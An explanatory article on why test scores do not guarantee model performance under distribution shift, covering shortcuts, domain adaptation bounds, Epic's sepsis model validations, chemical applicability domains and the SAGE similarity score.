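# Generalisation to new data and the use of out-of-distribution scores in building and testing models

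## Why a good test result does not guarantee performance on new data

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to give correct outputs for data it was not trained on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model reproduces the known answers, or labels, in a collection of examples. A large model can simply memorise those examples, so developers test it on others that they kept back. A high score on these is the usual evidence that a model is fit for use. But the kept-back examples normally come from the same hospitals, cameras or websites as the training examples, and from the same years, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems for a model that will be used elsewhere and later.

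Statisticians describe a source of data by its distribution, meaning the probability of each possible combination of input and label. Data from the same distribution as the training examples are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. Because models can fail under such shifts, researchers have devised scores that rate how far a new input departs from the training data. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson, 2025) proposes one. Which failures such a score can predict depends on why models fail on new data.

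### What a test score establishes

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set, which some medical papers call the tuning set, to make choices that training does not make, such as the size of the model. The test set is used only at the end, to calculate the published score. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, divided chest X-rays from two hospital systems in the proportions 70:10:20 and kept all of a patient's images in the same part.

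The expected error of a model f is the probability that it gives the wrong label for an example picked at random from the distribution D. We can't compute it because we have only samples from D, so we estimate it with the test error, the share of wrong answers on the test set. If the test examples are independent draws from D and none of them influenced how the model was built, each test result is like a toss of a biased coin, and the statistics of coin tosses limit how far the test error is likely to be from the expected error. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) calculates that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two.

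Applying that result to future data requires assuming that they too are independent draws from D. This is called the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the "identically distributed" part as P_tr(X, Y) = P_te(X, Y), meaning that inputs X and labels Y have the same joint distribution in training as in the setting where the model has to perform. If the data are not independent, a score can look more precise than it is. For example, ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of ten patients, even though the number of images is the same. If the distributions differ, the problem is worse because the score measures the wrong quantity.

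Learning theory also offers guarantees that need no test set, only the error on the training examples. One of those in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in a given class:

expected error ≤ training error + √[ (4/m) · ( V · ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ) ) ]

Here m is the number of training examples and e is Euler's number. V, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that models of the class can label in every possible pattern, which is three for straight lines dividing a plane. The gap between training error and expected error shrinks with more examples and widens with a more flexible class of models. Other bounds in the survey replace V with another measure of flexibility or stability. All of them assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the data on which they bound the error.

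If the model moves to a hospital with a distribution D′, neither the formula nor the confidence interval around the test score limits its error there, because neither involves D′. A model with 2% test error could have any error from zero to 100% at the new hospital and still be consistent with both. A larger test set from the old hospital would only make the estimate of the error at that hospital more precise.

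### Four kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and a label y can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y). The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The inputs differ in frequency or appearance, but the correct label for a given input is the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night.

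Under label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose developers train a program on summer patients to diagnose influenza from symptoms. In January, a much larger share of patients have influenza, but the disease causes the same symptoms as in summer. The program's estimates of the probability of influenza will therefore be too low.

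Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes. For example, when a medical society lowers the blood-pressure threshold for hypertension, patients' readings stay the same, but some readings previously labelled "normal" are now labelled "hypertensive".

Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on, which means p(y) becomes positive for some y outside the set of training labels. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that encounters a Chinese road sign when its sign recogniser was trained only on European signs. A classifier that can output only its training labels will always misclassify such inputs. Much work on OOD detection reserves the term "semantic shift" for unknown classes, but Hodge and colleagues use it to cover both label shift and concept shift.

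Covariate shift changes how often different inputs appear but leaves their correct labels the same. It would not affect a perfect model, but it can lower the accuracy of an imperfect one. For example, a model might be right on 95% of cases in group A and 60% of cases in group B. If its test set, like its training set, contains nine members of A for every member of B, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. At a clinic in another town that sees the two groups in equal numbers, its accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, even though it is as accurate for each group as before. In general, its accuracy in percent is 60 + 35a, where a is the share of group A, so it can fall anywhere between 60% and 95%. The 91.5% was correct for the first town. Yu and colleagues mention the extreme form of this shift, in which a group that was a minority in the training data dominates the data that follow.

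A developer who knows about the groups can report accuracy separately for each and recompute the average for any new site. This works only if someone has recorded the groups and the 95% and 60% accuracies also hold at the new site. If the input reveals the group, the change of mix is a covariate shift. If it does not, and the same input goes with different labels in the two groups, then p(y | x) averaged over both groups changes with the mix, and the same influx of patients is a concept shift for this model.

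### Shortcuts and underspecification

When new data contains a different mix of cases, weaknesses that affected only a few cases in the test set can affect many more. Other weaknesses do not show up in the test set at all.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal cues from spurious ones. For a model that recognises cars, the body of the car is a causal cue and the highway behind it is a spurious one. Ordinary training does not stop the model from relying on the highway, and the model will do well on test photographs with similar backgrounds. Researchers call such reliance a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous.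 The ink may have carried information that the picture of the skin did not, because the doctors knew more about the patient than the camera recorded. If so, the most accurate possible model for those photographs has to use the ink. In practice, the model would help make the diagnosis, before there was any ink. Training on more photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen its reliance on the ink.

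The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues examines a shortcut in more detail. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 112,120 images) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396), and used 3,807 images from a network of hospitals in Indiana as an outside test. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

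The 0.931 was itself inflated, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, already gives a score of 0.861 on the combined test set. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The images contained enough information to identify the hospital, since a separate network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. To check that the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, varying only how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network did as well in Indiana as on its own test set. With a tenfold difference in rates, its score on its own test set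 rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The study's other comparisons are more mixed than its reputation suggests. The network trained only on NIH images fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained only on Mount Sinai images fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so a moderate drop there would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

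D'Amour and colleagues argue that shortcuts like the surgical-ink one explain only part of the problem. Two networks trained with the same recipe often have different defects, which a conflict between the training data and the intended use cannot fully explain. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has the solutions (5, 5) and (9, 1), which give very different values for x − y. Held-out accuracy is like the equation, and behaviour on new data is like x − y. Which model training produces can depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting values of the parameters. D'Amour and colleagues changed such details in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In every field, they found models that performed equally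 well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe one particular behaviour.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks to detect tumour in patches of tissue from Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on in-distribution data, accuracy at a hospital absent from the training data ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed alone cannot explain it.

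The remedy depends on which of the two problems is present. If the best model for the training data must use the ink, a model that ignores the ink will have lower test accuracy. If the problem is underspecification, the candidates may already include a good model with the same test accuracy as the others. The developer needs other information to pick it out, because the candidates all have the same held-out score.

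### How much theory can promise

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with a model trained on a source distribution and used on a target distribution. Its classical result replaces the missing guarantee with a conditional one. In the form that *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives, for problems with two labels, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · distance + λ

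Any two models in the class under consideration disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of models. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines λ as the lowest combined error on source and target that a single model can achieve.

The bound comes from comparing the model in use, h, with that best joint model, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the distance. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the distance plus λ, the combined source and target error of h*.

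Developers can estimate the source error from their own labelled data, and they can estimate the distance without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* shows that one can do this by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. If the classifier's error rates on the two sides add up to r, the estimate is 2(1 − r), which is zero for indistinguishable data and two for perfectly separable data. λ depends on the target labels, so no amount of unlabelled target data can reveal it. For example, if a target has exactly the same inputs as the source but every label is reversed, the distance is zero, yet a model with zero source error has a target error of 100%. The bound still holds, because any model that is right on the source is wrong on the target, which makes λ equal to 1.

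Authors often treat λ, the best achievable joint error on source and target data, as negligible. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* warns against ignoring it. One reason is that attempts to shrink the distance between source and target data can increase λ. A popular technique trains a network to represent source and target inputs so that a second network cannot tell them apart. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, earlier work found λ to be much higher with these representations than with those of an ordinary pretrained network.

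The bound can also be uninformative in the opposite case, when the distance is large. Zech and colleagues' hospital detector made errors on about 0.05% of NIH images and 0.02% of Mount Sinai images. If the pneumonia models belong to an equally capable class, the distance between the two hospitals is nearly two. Half of that distance is nearly one, so the bound permits a target error of nearly 100%. The actual drop in AUROC from the NIH to Mount Sinai was 0.055. A large distance therefore does not imply failure, just as the reversed labels show that a model can fail even when the distance is zero.

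### One vendor's models in many hospitals

When one company supplies the same model to many hospitals, testing it at each one is close to repeating an experiment. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American provider of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and obtained 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). When set to alert at a score of six or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

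The gap cannot be put down to different patients alone, because the two analyses also labelled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

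Later work supports the view that a model's performance also depends on where it is used. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 studies that tested Epic's models outside the company, on more than 2.3 million patients. One of these studies, which presumably used a single definition of sepsis, found that the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. For the models tested in more than one study, the pooled results compare with Epic's figures as follows.

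| Epic model | Patients or stays | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 542,983 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 922,754 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 145,595 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 217,885 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient no-show | 93,863 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, kept its performance almost exactly. The readmission model lost 0.03, the end-of-life index 0.13 and the no-show model 0.15. The sepsis model lost between 0.11 and 0.18, depending on which end of Epic's range is used as the baseline. Some of the outside studies covered unusual populations, such as only cancer patients or patients at a hospital in Switzerland, which makes this a harsher test than one in an ordinary American hospital. The averages also hide a lot of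 variation, and for every model in the table, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of it to real differences between studies rather than chance.

Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022 with a version that each hospital can fine-tune, or train further, on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. These good results do not prove that the model transfers, because all four systems had fine-tuned it first and nobody measured the unadjusted version. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model gives no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30%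 of the sepsis cases.

Even with local tuning, the alert threshold did not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those settings, 13% of the encounters flagged in Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold would have a model that ranks patients well but an alert that misses many sepsis cases or goes off too often. AUROC does not measure this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

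### When test accuracy does predict accuracy elsewhere

A large body of results on image recognition shows that test scores still have some value outside the distribution the test data came from. This work began with an experiment that found a substantial drop in scores on new data.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the main benchmark in computer vision. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and had workers on the same crowdsourcing platform check the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by repeating its original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than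 on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The best ImageNet model scored 83% on the original test set and 72% on the new one.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between old and new test error into three parts. The first, chance in drawing the new sample, was too small to matter with 10,000 images. The second was adaptation to the old test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for a decade, so the models may have learned those images' peculiarities. If so, the most recent models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions, despite the care taken to match them. When the team kept only the easiest of the new candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to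 their old levels.

The new test set had been matched to the old one by selection frequency, a measure of how readily human annotators accept an image under its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured these frequencies again in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that the matching procedure had introduced a statistical bias. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that nearly identical data is hard to obtain than that models fail badly on such data.

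The models kept their order on the new data. On ImageNet the new accuracy was close to 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. For the best model, which scored 82.9% on the old images, this formula predicts 71.8%, and the measured accuracy was 72.2%. Miller and colleagues then looked for similar linear relationships on other datasets, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted accuracy on ID data against accuracy on shifted data, after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, and computed R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. It was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet images, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along its line but rarely off it.

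The correlation between models' scores on the original test set and their scores on new data helps people choose among models, but it is less useful for predicting how well the chosen model will do. The lines fitted to these scores run below the diagonal, where the two scores would be equal, so a model can lose ten points on new data even when the correlation is nearly perfect. Finding out where a line runs requires labelling data from the new source and testing several models on it.

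Not all shifts produce a linear relationship between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 is the clearest exception in the study by Miller and colleagues. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the correlation there, and strong data augmentation, which varies the training images artificially, narrowed the spread without removing it. Random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, R² was 0.881 among pretrained models and only 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Using a simplified mathematical model, Miller and colleagues trace some of these differences to whether the shift changes how the input features vary together. This is a candidate explanation, and it gives a hospital no practical way to know beforehand whether its data will follow the linear pattern, as ImageNet does, or break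 it, as Camelyon17 does.

The recent hospital data are similarly mixed. Epic's second sepsis model outperformed the first at all four sites, as expected if rankings are stable. The ranking was not stable across different tasks, where nobody has claimed that models follow a common line. Epic reported scores of 0.89 for its end-of-life index and 0.80 for its deterioration index, but the outside studies found 0.76 and 0.79, which reversed their order.

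## The view that new data should be scored by its similarity to the training data

A test score applies to data like the test data, so anyone with new data needs to know how similar it is to the test data. Similarity estimation measures this on a continuous scale, for a single sample or a whole dataset, but does not determine where the data came from.

The case for such a score is clearest for a hospital that has bought a model. The hospital has plenty of images of its own patients but no labels for them, so it cannot measure the model's error, and it often cannot look inside the model. A similarity score requires only a record of the training data, and it still applies when the vendor replaces the model with another trained on the same data. Because the score is graded, each user can also decide how much unfamiliarity to accept. A user can accept more if the program only sorts X-rays into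 a reading order for a radiologist than if it sends patients home.

The model's own confidence, the obvious alternative to a similarity score, comes with every prediction but is itself a product of the training data and can be meaningless far from them. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) illustrates this with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The spread between the trees' predictions is a common measure of the model's uncertainty. Beyond the range of the training data, this spread stays constant while the predictions become highly unreliable. Schreyer and colleagues report a similar case in image recognition, where a classifier assigned perfect confidence to its labels for images of random coloured noise.

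### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The structure is represented as a list of numbers called descriptors. Software can calculate descriptors for almost any compound, so the model will return predictions even for compounds that barely resemble those in the training set. Chemists therefore define an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they consider the model's predictions reliable.

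Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, looked for a quantity that separates well-predicted molecules from badly predicted ones. They ran cross-validation, in which each part of the data in turn serves as the test set, on 20 sets of in-house measurements. Two useful quantities were a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules whose similarity to it exceeded a chosen cut-off. Molecules that scored high on these had the smallest prediction errors.

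A widely used rule turns the distance into a yes-or-no boundary. Zhu, Rusyn and colleagues (2008), in *Use of Cell Viability Assay Data Improves the Prediction Accuracy*, applied it to models that predict whether a chemical causes cancer in rodents. They treated each compound as a point whose coordinates are its descriptors and measured the straight-line distance from a new compound to its nearest neighbours in the training set. They considered a prediction unreliable if a distance exceeded

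threshold = ȳ + Zσ

Here ȳ is the average distance between a training compound and its nearest neighbour in the training set, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and Z is a number the user chooses. With an average of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.4 and Z = 0.5, the threshold is 1.2. Zhu and colleagues call Z arbitrary and took the value of 0.5 from earlier work. This value is strict, because 31% of the training compounds would themselves lie beyond the threshold if the distances followed a normal distribution. *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, a study of malaria drugs, uses the same formula and value of Z.

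Other chemists test several thresholds before choosing one. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* scores each compound by its average Tanimoto similarity to the three most similar training compounds. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features that two compounds share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The study then compares the precision of predictions at different thresholds.

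*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* notes that no method of drawing the boundary is generally accepted. The study tried several on its own models and measured both how much performance improved when it dropped the predictions outside the domain and what share of compounds remained, known as coverage. Both measures are necessary because a method can look accurate simply by rejecting all but the easiest compounds.

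### The area of applicability of a map

Environmental scientists face the same problem when they draw maps. They train a model on places where someone has taken samples, then use climate or satellite data to predict values everywhere else. Meyer and Pebesma mention a world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, even though the training data contained no samples from either. Mapmakers often leave out Antarctica because it is so obviously different, but differences elsewhere can be hard to spot, such as an unfamiliar combination of familiar temperatures and rainfall.

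To find such places, they calculate a dissimilarity index for every location on the map. They put the predictor variables on a common scale, by subtracting each variable's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, and multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model. They then measure the distance from the new location to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance between pairs of training points:

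dissimilarity index = distance to nearest training point / average distance between training points

These are distances between values of the variables, not distances on the ground, so a new place has an index of zero if its climate is identical to that of a training point on another continent. In an example from the preprint of Meyer and Pebesma (2020), the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07. The new location is therefore slightly farther from its closest match than training points are from each other on average.

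The area of applicability is the part of the map where the index is below a threshold set by cross-validation. The training points are divided into groups, or folds, and the model predicts each fold after training on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index of each training point using only points from other folds. These values show how far the predicted points were from the data used to train the model, and so up to what distance the cross-validation error is informative. The threshold is the largest of these values that is not an outlier. A value is an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the two percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30, the limit is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, and the location with an index of 1.07 is well outside the area. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for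 checking spatial models, uses the outlier limit itself as the threshold.

In the preprint, Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training points' index values. They had simulated 972 mapping tasks across Europe, for which they knew the true value at every location, and tried six percentiles. At the 95th, the average error inside the area came closest to the cross-validation error. The journal version replaced this with the outlier rule. For normally distributed distances, the chemists' rule with Z = 0.5 excludes 31% of the training data, the 95th percentile excludes 5%, and the outlier rule excludes about 0.35%.

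The estimated error and the area of applicability also depend on how the folds are made. If the samples come from a few clusters and the folds are random, nearly every point has a close neighbour in another fold, so the estimated error is low and the area is small. If the folds are whole clusters, the model has to predict points farther from its training data, so the estimated error and the area are both larger. Both areas are valid, but each goes with the error estimate from the same folds, so it is a mistake to quote the low error with the large area.

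The distance to the nearest training point also does not reflect how many other training points are nearby. A location near one isolated sample gets the same index as one equally far from a dense group of samples. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also calculates the local density of training points, much as Sheridan's team counted neighbouring molecules.

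Weighting the variables by their importance makes the index depend on the model, which gives up part of what made similarity attractive to the hospital, but it prevents some false alarms. If a model ignores soil acidity, an unprecedented acidity cannot affect its predictions, yet an unweighted distance would still flag it. Any measure of similarity requires someone to decide which features count, and this is harder with images because they have no short list of named variables to weight.

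### Measures for one sample and for a whole dataset

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly because moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel without changing anything that matters. A neural network can instead turn each image into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that ideally keeps what is relevant. The score is then the distance from the new image's embedding to the nearest embeddings of training images. This score misses any difference that the network discards, because two images that differ only in that way get the same embedding.

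Reconstruction error is another score for single samples. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input into an embedding and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from it. Because the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only training images, its error is usually higher on unfamiliar ones. But the error also depends on how much detail an image contains, so a simple image can have a low error even if it is unlike the training images.

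Other measures compare entire datasets. One is the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a function k, called a kernel, that rates how similar two inputs are. With x and x′ drawn from the training data and y and y′ from the new data, its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If both datasets come from the same distribution, inputs are on average as similar across the datasets as within them, so the result is close to zero. Another method, used in domain adaptation to estimate the distance between source and target, is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

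Dataset measures can reveal shifts that sample-level scores miss. When the earlier model moved to a second town, group B, for which it was less accurate, made up half of the patients instead of a tenth. Every patient there may closely resemble patients in the training data, in which case a sample-level score would flag nobody even though accuracy falls. Comparing the two datasets would show the change. Sample-level scores can in turn detect problems that dataset measures miss. If a faulty scanner spoils 20 images out of 10,000, the average difference between the datasets hardly changes, but each spoiled image may be far from any training image. Schreyer and colleagues see this ability to pick out individual samples as the main advantage of embedding distances over whole-dataset tests.

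A classifier trained to separate new data from training data gives each sample a score that depends on how common the sample is in both datasets, not just in the training data. If the datasets are equally large, the ideal classifier gives each input the probability p_new / (p_new + p_old), where p_new and p_old are the input's frequencies in the new and training data. If the classifier can recognise only the group, a patient from group B in the second town gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. This score could be misread as showing that the patient is unlike the training patients, although one in ten of them belonged to group B. In a third town with the same mix of groups as the training data, the same patient would get 0.5.

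Some chemists avoid this by training the classifier without new data. In one method that *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares, the classifier learns to separate the training compounds from a scrambled copy of them, made by shuffling the descriptor values. The copy has the same values but in combinations that real compounds seldom have. If the classifier classifies a new compound as scrambled, the compound is considered outside the domain. The maximum mean discrepancy also becomes a sample-level score if the new dataset consists of one sample. With a typical kernel, for which k(y, y) is always 1, the only term that depends on the sample is its average similarity to the training data. That single value cannot show whether the sample is a rare case from the old distribution or an ordinary case from a new one.

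Most dataset measures use only the inputs. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, also use the labels. They train one model on each dataset and test it on the other. Their cross-learning score is the average, over the two datasets, of how much worse the model trained on the other dataset does than one trained on the same dataset. In the earlier example, where the target has the same inputs as the source but every label reversed, the maximum mean discrepancy is zero, but the cross-learning score is 1 because each model gets everything wrong on the other's data. The score requires labels from both datasets. A hospital with labels for its own images could use them to measure the error of the model it has bought, so the score is more useful for deciding which existing dataset to train a new model on, which is the main use Sun and colleagues propose.

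### How SAGE calculates its score

In February 2025, Schreyer and colleagues proposed the supervised autoencoder for generalizability estimation (SAGE), which combines embedding distance, reconstruction error and classifier confidence. They describe it as a companion to a dataset. Whoever holds the training data builds it once, and users can then score new samples for any model trained on those data.

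SAGE consists of three neural networks. The encoder compresses the input. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it reduces the 784 pixels of an image to two numbers. The decoder produces an approximate copy of the image from those two numbers, and the task module predicts the digit from them. All three are trained together to minimise the sum of the reconstruction error and the classification error. The task module plays the same role as the importance weights in the dissimilarity index, because it pushes the encoder to keep what distinguishes one digit from another. However, the weights come from the model in use, while the task module is part of SAGE, so another model trained on the same digits might rely on features that SAGE's encoder has discarded.

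Once trained, SAGE makes three measurements on each new image:

- the average distance from its embedding to the 100 nearest embeddings of training images;
- the reconstruction error, as the mean squared difference between the original and restored pixels;
- the uncertainty of the task module, as the negative logarithm of its confidence in the digit it names.

Before the last of these, Schreyer and colleagues adjust the confidence on 2,000 validation images to match how often the task module is right. For regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class, the third measure uses the predicted value.

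The three measurements have different units, so SAGE converts each into the share of training images with a more extreme value. An image that lies farther from its neighbours than 90% of training images do has a share of 0.10 for distance. The score is the geometric mean of the three shares:

SAGE score = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃)^(1/3)

An image with shares of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02 has a score of 0.0008^(1/3) = 0.093, the geometric mean of the shares, so a threshold of 0.1 discards it. Their arithmetic mean is 0.173, which is above the threshold. With the geometric mean, a very low share on any one measure is enough to discard an image. A share below 0.001 puts the score below 0.1 whatever the other shares are, and an image more extreme than every training image on one measure scores zero.

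The score should not be read as a probability, although it looks like one. Each share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the training data, so a threshold of 0.1 on a single share would remove 10% of the data. For three independent shares, the proportion of training data with a score below t is t³ · (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln(t³). At t = 0.1 this is 3.2%. In the MNIST experiment, the threshold removed 6.3% of the training images, about halfway between the 3.2% expected for independent shares and the 10% expected for three identical ones.

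The 6.3% shows that the three measures overlap, at least for unusual images, although Schreyer and colleagues call them independent on the basis of their correlations. The training images' average score of 0.444 also points to some overlap, since it would be 0.42 with independent shares and 0.50 with identical ones. The overlap does no harm in itself, but it means that how much ordinary data the filter will remove can't be calculated from the threshold alone and has to be measured for each dataset.

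Comparing new images with training images carries a further risk. Because the autoencoder was trained on the training images, it might restore them unusually well, which would make every new image look strange. The dissimilarity index avoids a similar problem by ignoring neighbours from the same fold. SAGE has no such safeguard, but the problem did not appear on MNIST, where the average score was 0.441 for test images and 0.444 for training images.

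### Results on digits, photographs and shellfish

Schreyer and colleagues altered 8,000 MNIST test images in eight ways to produce data unlike the training data. The alterations were horizontal and vertical flips, black-white inversion, blurring, two strengths of noise and two of elastic stretching. The altered images had an average score of 0.075, and most scored at or near zero. Heavy noise and inversion produced the lowest scores, while lightly stretched digits, which a person could easily read, scored among the highest. The score therefore reflected the severity of the alteration, as a graded measure should.

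They then used the score as a filter for a classifier that had no part in building SAGE. They measured the classifier's performance by F1, which combines the share of its answers for a digit that are right with the share of that digit's images that it finds. F1 was 0.99 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on the altered ones. After they removed the altered images with scores below 0.05, F1 was 0.90 on the rest. The paper shows only in a plot how many altered images remained. They must have been a minority, because most altered images scored close to zero, and the improvement applies only to the images that remained.

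SAGE also gave better results as a filter than any of its three measures alone, but the comparison used the same threshold for each score rather than keeping the same share of images. A threshold of 0.1 removes 10% of the training images when applied to a single measure and 6.3% when applied to the SAGE score. The share of altered images removed can also differ, so part of SAGE's advantage may come from filtering more or less strictly.

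The colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were a harder test. Two numbers per image were no longer the best choice, as the training error kept falling until the embedding had 16, and the main experiment used that size. The team took an encoder already trained on ImageNet and taught it to separate the ten classes before adding the decoder. They also added two colour effects to the list of alterations. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises how many of a classifier's answers are right as less confident answers are included. For a separate classifier on the altered photographs, average precision rose from 0.44 without filtering to 0.86 at a threshold of 0.2. Photographs flipped horizontally scored about the same as untouched ones, which is reasonable because an animal such as a horse can face either way.

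The third dataset is a table of eight characteristics, such as length and weight, of 4,177 abalone, a kind of sea snail. The task is to predict the number of rings in the shell, which indicates the animal's age. The embedding was a single number. The alterations included noise, missing characteristics, and measurements doubled or halved to imitate a larger or smaller species. Most altered records had much lower scores than the training data. As the threshold rose, the error of a separate random forest fell on both the altered records and the original test data, though the paper gives the amounts only in plots.

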